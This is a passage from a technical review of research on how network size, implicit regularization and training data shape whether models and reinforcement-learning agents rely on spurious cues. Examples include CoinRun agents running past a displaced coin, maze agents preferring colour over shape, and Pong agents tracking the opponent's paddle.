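The last row assumes that the cause and the cue are both wrong in one example. Keeping the weights small favours the cause if the model can detect it reliably, and favours the cue if following the cue leaves fewer examples to memorize.

### Where larger networks generalized better

Song and colleagues first added layers to a linear policy for the linear quadratic regulator. A chain of linear layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, so any difference must come from training. Adding layers narrowed the generalization gap, and so did widening a two-layer policy. In both cases, the overall policy matrix also became smaller by several measures.

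Some of this may come from the initial weights. Each layer started as a rotation scaled by 0.5, so a chain of two layers had an initial strength of at most 0.25, and a chain of five about 0.03. In the one-step problem, the error left by random initial weights grows with the square of their size. A deeper chain would therefore start with less of that error, regardless of how depth affects later training.

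The results were less regular for neural networks trained with PPO on simulated control tasks. Adding layers with tanh units improved test performance on CartPole, and widening networks with ReLU units improved it on Swimmer. But deep tanh networks can have vanishing gradients, which hurt even training performance on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made deeper ReLU networks train more stably and generalize better. The researchers note that earlier work on grid worlds found no such benefit from size, and suggest the effect may be specific to observational overfitting.

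They then turned the state of each task into an 84-by-84 image. A fixed network generated one half, and a network that changed with the level generated the other. Of three convolutional networks, NatureCNN (about 600,000 parameters) did worst, IMPALA (about 622,000) did better and IMPALA-LARGE (about 823,000) did best, the same order as on CoinRun. NatureCNN and IMPALA differ in size by less than 4%, so the arrangement of the layers evidently matters too.

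A memorization test supports that reading. The researchers showed the networks only the level-specific half of the image, so a network could succeed only by learning each level's coding separately. On the linear quadratic regulator task, NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-LARGE, which has the most parameters, couldn't memorize even 2. The researchers attribute this to implicit regularization from the residual blocks. The result could also mean that IMPALA-LARGE is harder to train on such images, but either way it would have trouble exploiting cues of this kind.

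Among much larger image-classification networks trained on 100 CoinRun levels, size predicted little about the score on new levels. Nearly all reached the maximum training score of 10. On new levels, residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5. VGG-16, a very large network, scored 3.0, while MobileNet, a small one designed for phones, scored 5.5. The best score was 6.5, from Inception-ResNet-v2.

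In another CoinRun experiment, larger fully connected networks generalized better. These agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so they had no fixed set of towers to memorize. The larger networks may have scored higher mainly because they were better at the game, rather than because they relied less on level-specific cues. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so we cannot tell from any of these scores whether larger networks relied less on that position.

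### Why weight sizes did not predict the gap

If small weights explain good generalization, one should be able to predict the gap from the weights. Several bounds from supervised learning try to do this. They start from the fact that a chain of layers K₀, K₁, …, K_j satisfies

‖K₀K₁⋯K_j‖ ≤ ‖K₀‖ · ‖K₁‖ ⋯ ‖K_j‖

where ‖K‖ is the most that K can stretch an input. The right-hand side can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they multiply both directions by 0.2, while the product of their norms is 4. The bounds then multiply this product by a term that depends on the number and size of the weights.

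When Song and colleagues added linear layers, these bounds grew rapidly while the actual gap shrank. When they varied width instead, only a product of the layers' nuclear norms tracked the gap. A layer's nuclear norm is the sum of how much it stretches each direction.

On CoinRun, normalized margins shrank as the networks grew, which wrongly suggested that larger networks would generalize worse. A normalized margin is the difference between the network's score for its chosen action and its score for the next best one, divided by a measure of the weights. Minimum norm is a well-defined explanation for a linear model, but no measure of size tested in this work reliably predicted the generalization gap for deep policies.

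### An architecture built to favour simple functions

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make larger networks useful by strengthening simplicity bias. Their network rescales each input using its running mean and variance, sends it along a direct linear path to which nonlinear layers add corrections, and normalizes the result before the output layer. To measure simplicity, they gave untrained networks a grid of 90,000 two-dimensional points and calculated how much of the output consisted of rapid changes. By this measure, SimBa favoured simpler functions than a standard network.

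Lee and colleagues trained simulated humanoids with SAC, an off-policy method that has a policy network and a value network, and increased the parameter count from 0.1 million to 17 million. As the networks grew, returns fell with the standard design but rose with SimBa. In further tests, enlarging only the value network generally helped, while enlarging only the policy network tended to lower the return. They suggest that a policy may be a simpler function to learn than a value function.

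These experiments measure how well and how quickly agents learn their training task, but none tests the agents after breaking a correlation that held in training. The inputs were mostly lists of numbers such as joint positions, and image-based learning was left to future work. If detecting the wall in the coin game takes a simpler function than detecting the coin, an architecture like this could even increase an agent's reliance on the wall.

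Rescaling the inputs might help with some cues. It would make readings of 3 and 1 equally large, which would reduce the stronger cue's share of a linear model's output from 90% to 50%. With images, however, the wall would still cover many more pixels than the coin after each pixel was rescaled.

### Where larger networks relied more on the cue

The best-known evidence that larger networks can do worse comes from supervised learning. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two tasks described earlier, identifying celebrities' hair colour and telling land birds from water birds. They weighted the training examples so that each combination of label and cue counted equally, then measured the error on the combination the network handled worst.

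| Data | Best result, from a small model | Models large enough to fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error fell as the models grew in all three cases. Larger models did worse only on the rare combinations, which they had fitted perfectly in training.

The weighting explains much of the difference. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so giving them more weight makes the cue a poor guide to the weighted labels. A large model fits all the examples regardless of how we weight them. In the example with private readings, the smallest solution would be the same whatever weight we gave each exception.

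In the artificial data, the cue matched the label in 90% of 3,000 examples and was much less noisy than the cause. A large model did best when the researchers replaced the cue with noise, and also when they made the cue match the label in exactly half the examples. They also proved that, in a linear version, the squared size of a solution based on the cue needs to grow only with the number of examples where the cue is wrong, while the squared size of a solution based on a noisy cause has to grow with the total number of examples.

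This suggested that discarding most of the ordinary examples might help. Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the hair-colour data, so that all four combinations were equally common. A large network trained on this small set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data. The two networks had about the same average error.

Without any weighting or discarding, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examined this ordinary training more closely in image and language models. Larger networks never did worse on the rare groups, and with pretraining they sometimes did better. For example, a pretrained 152-layer network had about 18% less error on the worst group of birds than an 18-layer one. Networks trained from scratch didn't improve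 with size. Presumably the larger pretrained networks could already recognize birds more reliably, which would leave fewer examples for them to memorize.

Nagarajan and colleagues ask why a classifier would use a cue with exceptions when the cause is always right and a straight boundary can separate the labels by it. They observed that fitting more images takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult images. Let W_all be the length of the shortest weight vector that classifies all the images by the cause alone, and W_min the length needed for just the exceptions. When exceptions are rare, W_min is much smaller, so the classifier can save weight by using the cue for most images. For a cue that reads +1 or −1, they prove that its maximum-margin weight satisfies

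1 − 2√(W_min / W_all) ≤ w_cue ≤ W_all / W_min − 1

If W_min is 4% of W_all, the cue's weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the cue lowers the output by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an image whose output was 1. If W_min is 90% of W_all, the cue's weight is at most 0.11. The theorem explains why small weights can favour a cue, but it does not compare models of different sizes.

Training time is another problem. In the earlier example with a single exception, a network trained by gradient descent should eventually stop using the cue, but the cue's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t after training time t. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million. To isolate this effect, the researchers copied the images that agreed with the cue until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying doesn't change the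 maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the copied data relied more on the cue.

### Overparameterization as a hidden penalty

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) connects network width to ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance on a cue by replacing the cause with an unrelated one and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

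A small example shows what the ridge penalty does. Let the cause and the cue each be one number with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and let the label equal the cause. With unlimited data, the weight on the cue is

w_cue = 0.9λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

| Penalty λ | Weight on the cause | Weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
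| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the model ignores the cue, since the cause alone gives perfect predictions. A moderate penalty favors splitting the weight between the cause and the cue, because two weights of 0.5 have half the sum of squares of a single weight of 1. A very large penalty shrinks both weights.

With noisy labels and limited data, some penalty also improves predictions on new examples of the same kind. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty that minimizes the loss on such examples lies in the range where reliance on the cue still rises with the penalty. An engineer who tunes a model for the best score on such examples will therefore choose one that relies on the cue to some extent, because the cue improves predictions as long as it stays correlated with the cause.

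To represent a wide network, they use a layer of p random units and train only the weights that follow it. Let n be the number of training examples, and let the cause and the cue have d dimensions each. If p is much larger than n, the network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²p)) · λ

where μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function and μ̃ the nonlinear part. Even with λ = 0, the wide network behaves as if it had a ridge penalty. In one experiment, tanh units gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and more nearly linear units gave about 0.005. Only the network with tanh units relied noticeably on the cue.

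With λ = 0, the effective penalty doesn't depend on p, so making an already wide network wider should change nothing. With a fixed explicit penalty, it would lower the total penalty. The theorem explains why a wide nonlinear network can rely on a cue that an unpenalized linear model ignores, but it doesn't predict that reliance keeps growing with size. The random units also stay fixed, so a network of this kind can't learn to detect a coin.

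### A possible reconciliation

The two sets of results might be consistent if the effect of small weights depends on how many levels share a cue, a hypothesis that none of these studies tested directly. A linear model needs one weight of 1 to rely on the cause. It needs m weights of 1, whose squares sum to m, to rely on a private gauge in each of m levels. It needs only one weight of 1/3, whose square is about 0.11, to rely on a shared cue with readings of 3. A preference for small weights would then discourage reliance on level-specific cues like the painted towers and encourage reliance on shared cues like the wall.

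Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments are consistent with this, since their cues were all level-specific and the linear policies that generalized better were also smaller. The lack of a trend among the large image-classification networks fits less well, but those networks differ in many ways besides size, which could hide a modest effect.

The supervised experiments mostly involve one cue shared by most of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues' result fits the hypothesis, but only for weighted training and a cause that is hard to detect. Hermann and colleagues' finding that shortcut bias grew with depth also fits, as does the direction of Bombari and Mondelli's effective penalty, though the penalty stops changing once the network is wide. Pham and colleagues' results for pretrained networks point the other way, so the hypothesis has to allow for changes in how well a network can detect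 the cause.

Small weights can favour the cause only if the cue is sometimes wrong. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a simple linear cue comes to dominate a more complicated rule when the correlation is as strong as possible. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) tests the effect of exceptions in image classifiers by varying weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. When the cue was right 95% of the time, intermediate decay gave the highest accuracy on clean images, about 58%. With weaker decay the networks kept relying on the cue, and stronger decay suppressed learning. When the cue was always right, accuracy with intermediate decay was 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

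The result hardest to fit with the others comes from *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026). They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if it ever got every example right in a test set where the cue was always wrong.

| Network | Successful runs, cue right 50% of the time | Successful runs, cue right 90% of the time |
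|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 77% |

With the strong shared cue, the larger networks were much more likely to learn the true rule, contrary to the hypothesis. Chou and Hoang suggest that a network quickly fits the examples that agree with the cue, so those examples then produce almost no gradient and the exceptions produce most of it. A two-layer network can then reorganize around the true rule, but a one-layer network usually doesn't. They describe this evidence as correlational. With stronger weight decay, about as many of the largest networks learned the true rule at some point, but 15 of the 21 successful runs later went back to the cue.

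The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for networks that can already compute both features. If a small network can't detect a coin on a ledge, a larger one may rely less on the wall because it can also detect the coin. Researchers could test the hypothesis in agents by varying the network's width while keeping the levels fixed, once with many level-specific cues and once with a single shared cue.

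### Networks that learn from their own estimates

Value-based methods such as DQN may have a different implicit regularization, because their targets include the network's own estimates. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this kind of bootstrapping, known as temporal difference learning, with a separate stored value for each situation. They split the error into patterns, and each pattern shrinks in proportion to

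exp(−t(1 − γλ))

where λ is close to 1 for a smooth pattern, which changes little from one step to the next, and negative for one that tends to change sign. With γ = 0.99, an error shared by all situations (λ = 1) shrinks at a rate of 0.01, and one that reverses at every step (λ = −1) shrinks at a rate of 1.99, or 199 times as fast. Fitting observed returns directly would shrink both at the same rate.

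Neural networks are biased towards smooth functions, but Lyle and colleagues found that on tasks with dense reward, networks trained with temporal difference learning generalized less between situations than untrained networks or networks trained with policy gradients. An update in one situation hardly changed the predictions in others, much as in a lookup table. Training a new network to copy the finished policy improved performance on unseen Procgen levels.

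Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, study agents that learn from a fixed record of past play. In supervised learning with noisy labels, training tends towards solutions where Σ‖∇f(x)‖² is small, so that small changes in the weights have little effect on the outputs. For temporal difference learning they derive a different quantity. Leaving out a factor that describes the noise, it is

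Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ Σ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of an action, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Training can lower this quantity by making the network represent consecutive situations in similar ways, even when that hurts its value estimates.

On data from two Atari games, this similarity kept growing under Q-learning but stayed low when the network learned from observed returns or bootstrapped using only the next actions in the record. The growth appeared when the targets could involve actions missing from the record, so bootstrapping alone did not cause it. Penalizing the similarity improved performance by about 60% on the harder tasks of a standard robotics benchmark.

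These two findings are hard to combine because one describes too little sharing between situations and the other too much. They concern different settings, and neither study tested false cues. In the coin game, consecutive images contain nearly the same scenery, so a network could easily make their representations similar by encoding the scenery. That might increase reliance on level-specific cues, but this is a guess. Song and colleagues leave open whether the benefits they found from larger networks extend to Q-learning.

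For agents that learn from images, what each part of the network has to learn may matter more than the number of weights. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, for example, separating the policy and value networks helped more than giving a shared network four times as many weights.

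## What agents learned when cue and goal coincided

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers and small calculations. A more direct test is to train agents in games where a cue and the rewarded object always coincide, then separate the two and see which one the agents follow.

### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on modified Procgen games with PPO, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The policy and the value function shared a convolutional network.

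In CoinRun, the coin was worth 10 points and lay next to the wall at the right end of every training level. In the test levels, it lay at a random place the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

A runner that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway, so the researchers measured how often a runner would have missed an invisible coin. Even agents trained with every coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so the coin evidently influenced them slightly.

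Other agents trained with randomly placed coins in some of their levels. When 2% of levels had them, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, agents skipped the coin only about a third as often. Higher percentages reduced skipping further.

In the next game, a mouse had to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, and varied the region's size. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

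This result differs from the CoinRun one because how widely the exceptions are spread matters as well as how many there are. Even a small region puts the cheese outside the exact corner in most levels, but the cheese is still near the corner in all of them. A mouse can therefore do well by heading for the region and looking for cheese once it arrives. In CoinRun, the displaced coins could be anywhere along the level.

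In a third experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding rounds in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, they took the gem in 89% of 102 rounds.

In the last game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of a round trying to reach the keys pictured in the inventory display at the top of the screen, apparently because it was responding to how keys looked, regardless of where on the screen they appeared.

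### Why the runner went right

There are at least three explanations for the CoinRun result, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving right is a simple policy | The runner keeps going if it can pass through the end wall | It passed through in all 114 cases |
| The wall is easier to detect than the coin | The runner stops at the wall or comes back to it | The policy did neither, but the value function rated the spot beside the wall highest |
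| Reward never separates the coin from the end of the level | A few displaced coins correct the agent | 2% of levels removed most of the failure |

The test with the passable wall counts against the idea that the policy was heading for the wall. The value function's output, however, was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no significant difference. Langosco and colleagues found this by comparing the output on 950 images from various stages of levels, with and without a coin.

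So a single network had learned two different correlates. As in the Ninja levels, predicting value requires different information than choosing an action. The wall helps the network predict value because it is a good sign that few steps and dangers remain. The network needs less information to choose an action, since the best move is nearly always to the right.

An agent may not need a cue to move right. In the original version of CoinRun, the runner always appears at the centre of the screen while the level scrolls past, so the agent doesn't have to locate anything to keep going right. It has to see pits and enemies whether it moves right or heads for the coin, but heading for the coin also requires it to detect the coin and compare the coin's position with the runner's.

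*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation some theoretical support. They measure a policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient, which describes the shape of the regret function around the policy's weights. Roughly, a policy is simple if many changes to the weights barely affect its regret. More settings of the weights then produce that policy, so training can find it more easily. Their theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a grid world, regret did fall in sudden steps as the complexity measure rose.

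If CoinRun training follows the same course, nothing would drive it on to a coin-seeking stage, because running right while avoiding obstacles already has almost no regret when every coin is at the end of the level. But the experiment did not compare two policies with equal regret, so this explanation extends the theory without testing it.

The simplicity explanation works less well for the cheese task. The mouse has to find its way around walls whether it is heading for the corner or the cheese, so going to the corner saves only the work of locating the target. A fixed position may be easier to learn than an object the mouse has to recognize.

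The third explanation in the table is almost certainly true but can't be complete, because a policy that seeks the coin would have earned just as much reward in training. The effect of displaced coins doesn't help decide between the other two, since both allow for correction once the cue starts to fail.

The number of exceptions needed to dislodge a shortcut might be more informative. On the compression account, a shortcut that saves more bits should take more exceptions to dislodge. Running right instead of seeking the coin seems to save more bits than going to the corner instead of seeking the cheese. Yet exceptions in 2% of levels were enough in CoinRun, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10% in their corner maze. The comparison is weak because the two experiments used different games and inputs. The gap could also arise because a runner passes close to most displaced coins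 and sometimes touches one by accident, whereas a mouse heading for the corner may never come near the cheese.

### Seeing the coin without going to it

An agent could ignore the coin because its network never detects coins, or because detecting one doesn't change what the agent does. Before the experiments with displaced coins, interpretability researchers had examined a CoinRun network to find out which objects it detected. They had trained it on the ordinary game for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200.

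They calculated how much each output of a hidden layer contributed to the value estimate. If a is the list of the layer's outputs for an image and V is the value as a function of those outputs, the contribution of output a_i is

a_i · ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂a_i (αa) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the outputs grow together from zero to their actual size, and the integral averages the effect of a small change in a_i along the way. The contributions sum to the value for the image minus the value with every output at zero.

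The researchers then grouped outputs that tended to contribute together. Several groups responded to recognizable objects, including buzzsaws, enemies, long walls facing left, and coins. In one round, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network misidentified the shape as a coin.

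To check whether the detectors affected behaviour, the researchers edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw detector. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. They didn't try this with the coin detector, so the experiment doesn't show whether that detector influenced the runner's moves.

Later tests suggest that the coin had little influence on the runner. When the same network played levels where the coin had been moved, the runner ignored it, touching it only by accident, and went on to the end of the level. The same analysis, repeated on these levels, no longer found a clean coin detector. Some groups of outputs responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground as well as coins. The network seems to have recognised the coin partly by its usual surroundings.

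Ordinary levels can't show whether the agent follows the coin or the long wall, because the two appear together at the end of each level. Suppose the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate on every training image, but their maps of contributions would differ. A positive contribution from the coin therefore doesn't imply that the agent would follow the coin if it were moved away from the wall.

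### Varied levels and readable features

The same researchers could interpret a network's features only if it had trained on many game levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops readable features for one level of detail, such as whole objects, only when its training data are varied at that same level, and that enough variety there is usually sufficient. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers could identify features that detected objects. They could make much less sense of features for finer detail or overall strategy.

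They tested the idea by varying the number of training levels and training two networks for each number. Two people then judged whether each network's features made sense, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table gives averages for some of the level counts.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
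| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective and varied widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one person found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network was trained on from the shape of the value curve. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

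After training on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly over a round, as if the network had memorized the number of steps left, and the network's features focused on irrelevant background objects. Training on more levels should reduce this reliance on level-specific cues, and the table is consistent with that.

But high scores in both columns don't measure how the agent responds when the coin moves, because none of these levels vary the coin's position. A network can have a readable coin detector, complete 99% of new levels, and still run past a coin that isn't at the end. If the hypothesis is right, varied layouts encourage the network to detect objects. To make the agent pursue the coin itself, training also has to vary where the coin lies relative to the wall.

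### The other paddle in Pong

Maps of what a network responds to can mislead in Pong as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that used the opponent's paddle to judge the height of the ball. The two heights are closely correlated because the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The agents' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to be playing sensibly.

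The researchers broke this correlation by editing the game's memory so that the opponent stayed still while the ball travelled towards the agent. The ball was still visible, so the agent's task was no harder, but its performance fell. The opponent's paddle is larger than the ball and moves only up and down, so availability and simplicity could both explain the agent's preference for it.

Pong is the clearest case in this work because the researchers knew which correlate to break. They also changed 14 other Atari games, mostly in ways that made them easier or no harder for people. Agents with the IMPALA design lost more than half their performance on 10 of the 15 games. Such a drop shows that the agents depended on something that changed, but usually not what it was. Colour changes are easier to interpret because they hardly affected agents that received objects instead of raw pixels. This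 suggests that some of the ordinary agents relied partly on colour.

### Which yellow?

The agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agents often couldn't see the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear completely about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. If an agent always takes the gem when it can't see the line, choosing the gem in 89% of all rounds would mean choosing it in only about 78% of the rounds where the line is visible.

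They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, so that both objects always had the same visible size and the agent could reach either without crossing the other. A training run took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million rounds.

The researchers measured each agent's competence as well as its preference, because a strange choice is weak evidence of a preference if the agent can hardly navigate. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random moves. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of rounds counted as a full preference.

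In mazes with textured backgrounds, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, some of the same agents preferred the gem and others preferred the line. When it was blue, they preferred the gem, and some of them navigated badly. Blue is the only colour grid in which a pure yellow object doesn't appear, so training hadn't taught the agents to look for a goal there.

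The colour-grid explanation accounts for most of this. When offered a green line, an agent that learned through the green grid appears to prefer shape, and one that learned through the red grid appears to prefer colour. The remaining difference between red and green lines probably came from the background textures, which are unevenly spread over the three grids. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

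Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, but when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. The researchers have no explanation. The reason may be that the yellow line also appears in the green grid, where the agents had never seen a goal. Their response to it could then depend largely on their random initial weights, so some would approach the line and others would avoid it.

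### A distribution instead of an answer

The agents in each group of 100 differed only in their random seed. Someone who knew everything else about the training set-up could therefore only make predictions such as "about half of these agents will prefer the green line".

A prediction that agents will choose the gem 60% of the time could mean that each agent chooses it in 60% of its rounds, or that 60% of the agents choose it in every round. A percentage pooled over many agents can't distinguish these cases, but testing each agent many times can. The 89% figure, from 102 rounds, measured how consistently agents behaved, not how often retraining would produce the same preference, although Langosco and colleagues report that their results held across several seeds.

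Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, to look for rare outcomes. White appears in all three grids, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random moves when both objects were lines, each in a single pure colour.

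The usual estimate that about 1 agent in 500 is an outlier is rough because it rests on one case, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so some agent was likely to stand out. Still, the white-gem agent's preference was not a sampling accident, because it was measured across 1,000 levels.

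Rare outcomes are hard to rule out by retraining. Somebody who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 500 agents. They would have to train about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Training that many is possible with a 5-by-5 maze but, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out, not with the largest AI models.

### Predicting the preference before the test

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the most direct test of availability in agents trained by reward. In their game with cheese on a dish, the agent's input was a stack of grids of zeros and ones, each marking the positions of one kind of object. The cheese had one grid, and the dish had several identical ones. The researchers varied the number of dish grids, which changed how strongly the dish appeared in the input without changing how well it predicted reward.

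In a linear model that starts from zero, a dish with D grids would supply D/(D + 1) of the output when dish and cheese coincide, or 50% for one grid and 86% for six. The trained agents changed in the same direction. With one grid for the dish, they were fairly robust even when few training levels separated the dish from the cheese. Extra grids made agents trained on randomly drawn levels significantly more likely to follow the dish.

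The main experiments used six grids, so the finding that 1% of conflicting levels was enough in that game applies to one way of encoding the dish and may not hold for the same game with a different input.

Brown and Young went further and tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone. Their model, called latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get the value v of an object. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

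p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model then simulates training on these few values instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. Each simulated step changes them by an amount proportional to

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p)

where τ is a constant that keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The factor p(1 − p) is the same one that weakens the policy gradient at very low and very high success rates. The changes stop when v reaches 1/τ. If the agent already values one feature of a new goal, v starts closer to that limit and the other feature gains less. The model can therefore reproduce the competition between features that Brown and Young saw in their two-stage agents.

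A table of fitted numbers determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that gain transfers to other features. The cross shape gains value fastest, at a rate of 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond shape and 1.6 for black. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, which may be why agents trained on black goals relied on shape.

With these numbers and all values starting at zero, training on a red cross puts about 67% of the goal's value on the shape and 33% on the colour. Training on a red diamond puts 44% on the shape and 56% on the colour. The real agents differed in the same way. The one trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses, and the one trained on red diamonds preferred red. Shape mattered more than colour on average, but not for the second agent.

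Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters to data from 298 agents, each tested on 276 pairs of objects. The model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% excluding rounds in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last stage of training scored 77.3% on the first measure, so earlier goals mattered a good deal. Their order mattered little on average, since ignoring it lowered the score only to 87.1%.

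Those scores come from agents included in the fit. Brown and Young also measured the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices for held-out agents. It was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a model that treated every outcome as equally likely. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted agents with two stages fairly well, with a mismatch of 0.185 against 0.378.

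These predictions depend on data from many similar agents. The fitted numbers apply to one network design in one kind of maze, and they would presumably be wrong for the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where colour had more influence. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single seed, so it's unclear from their data how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from chance differences between training runs.
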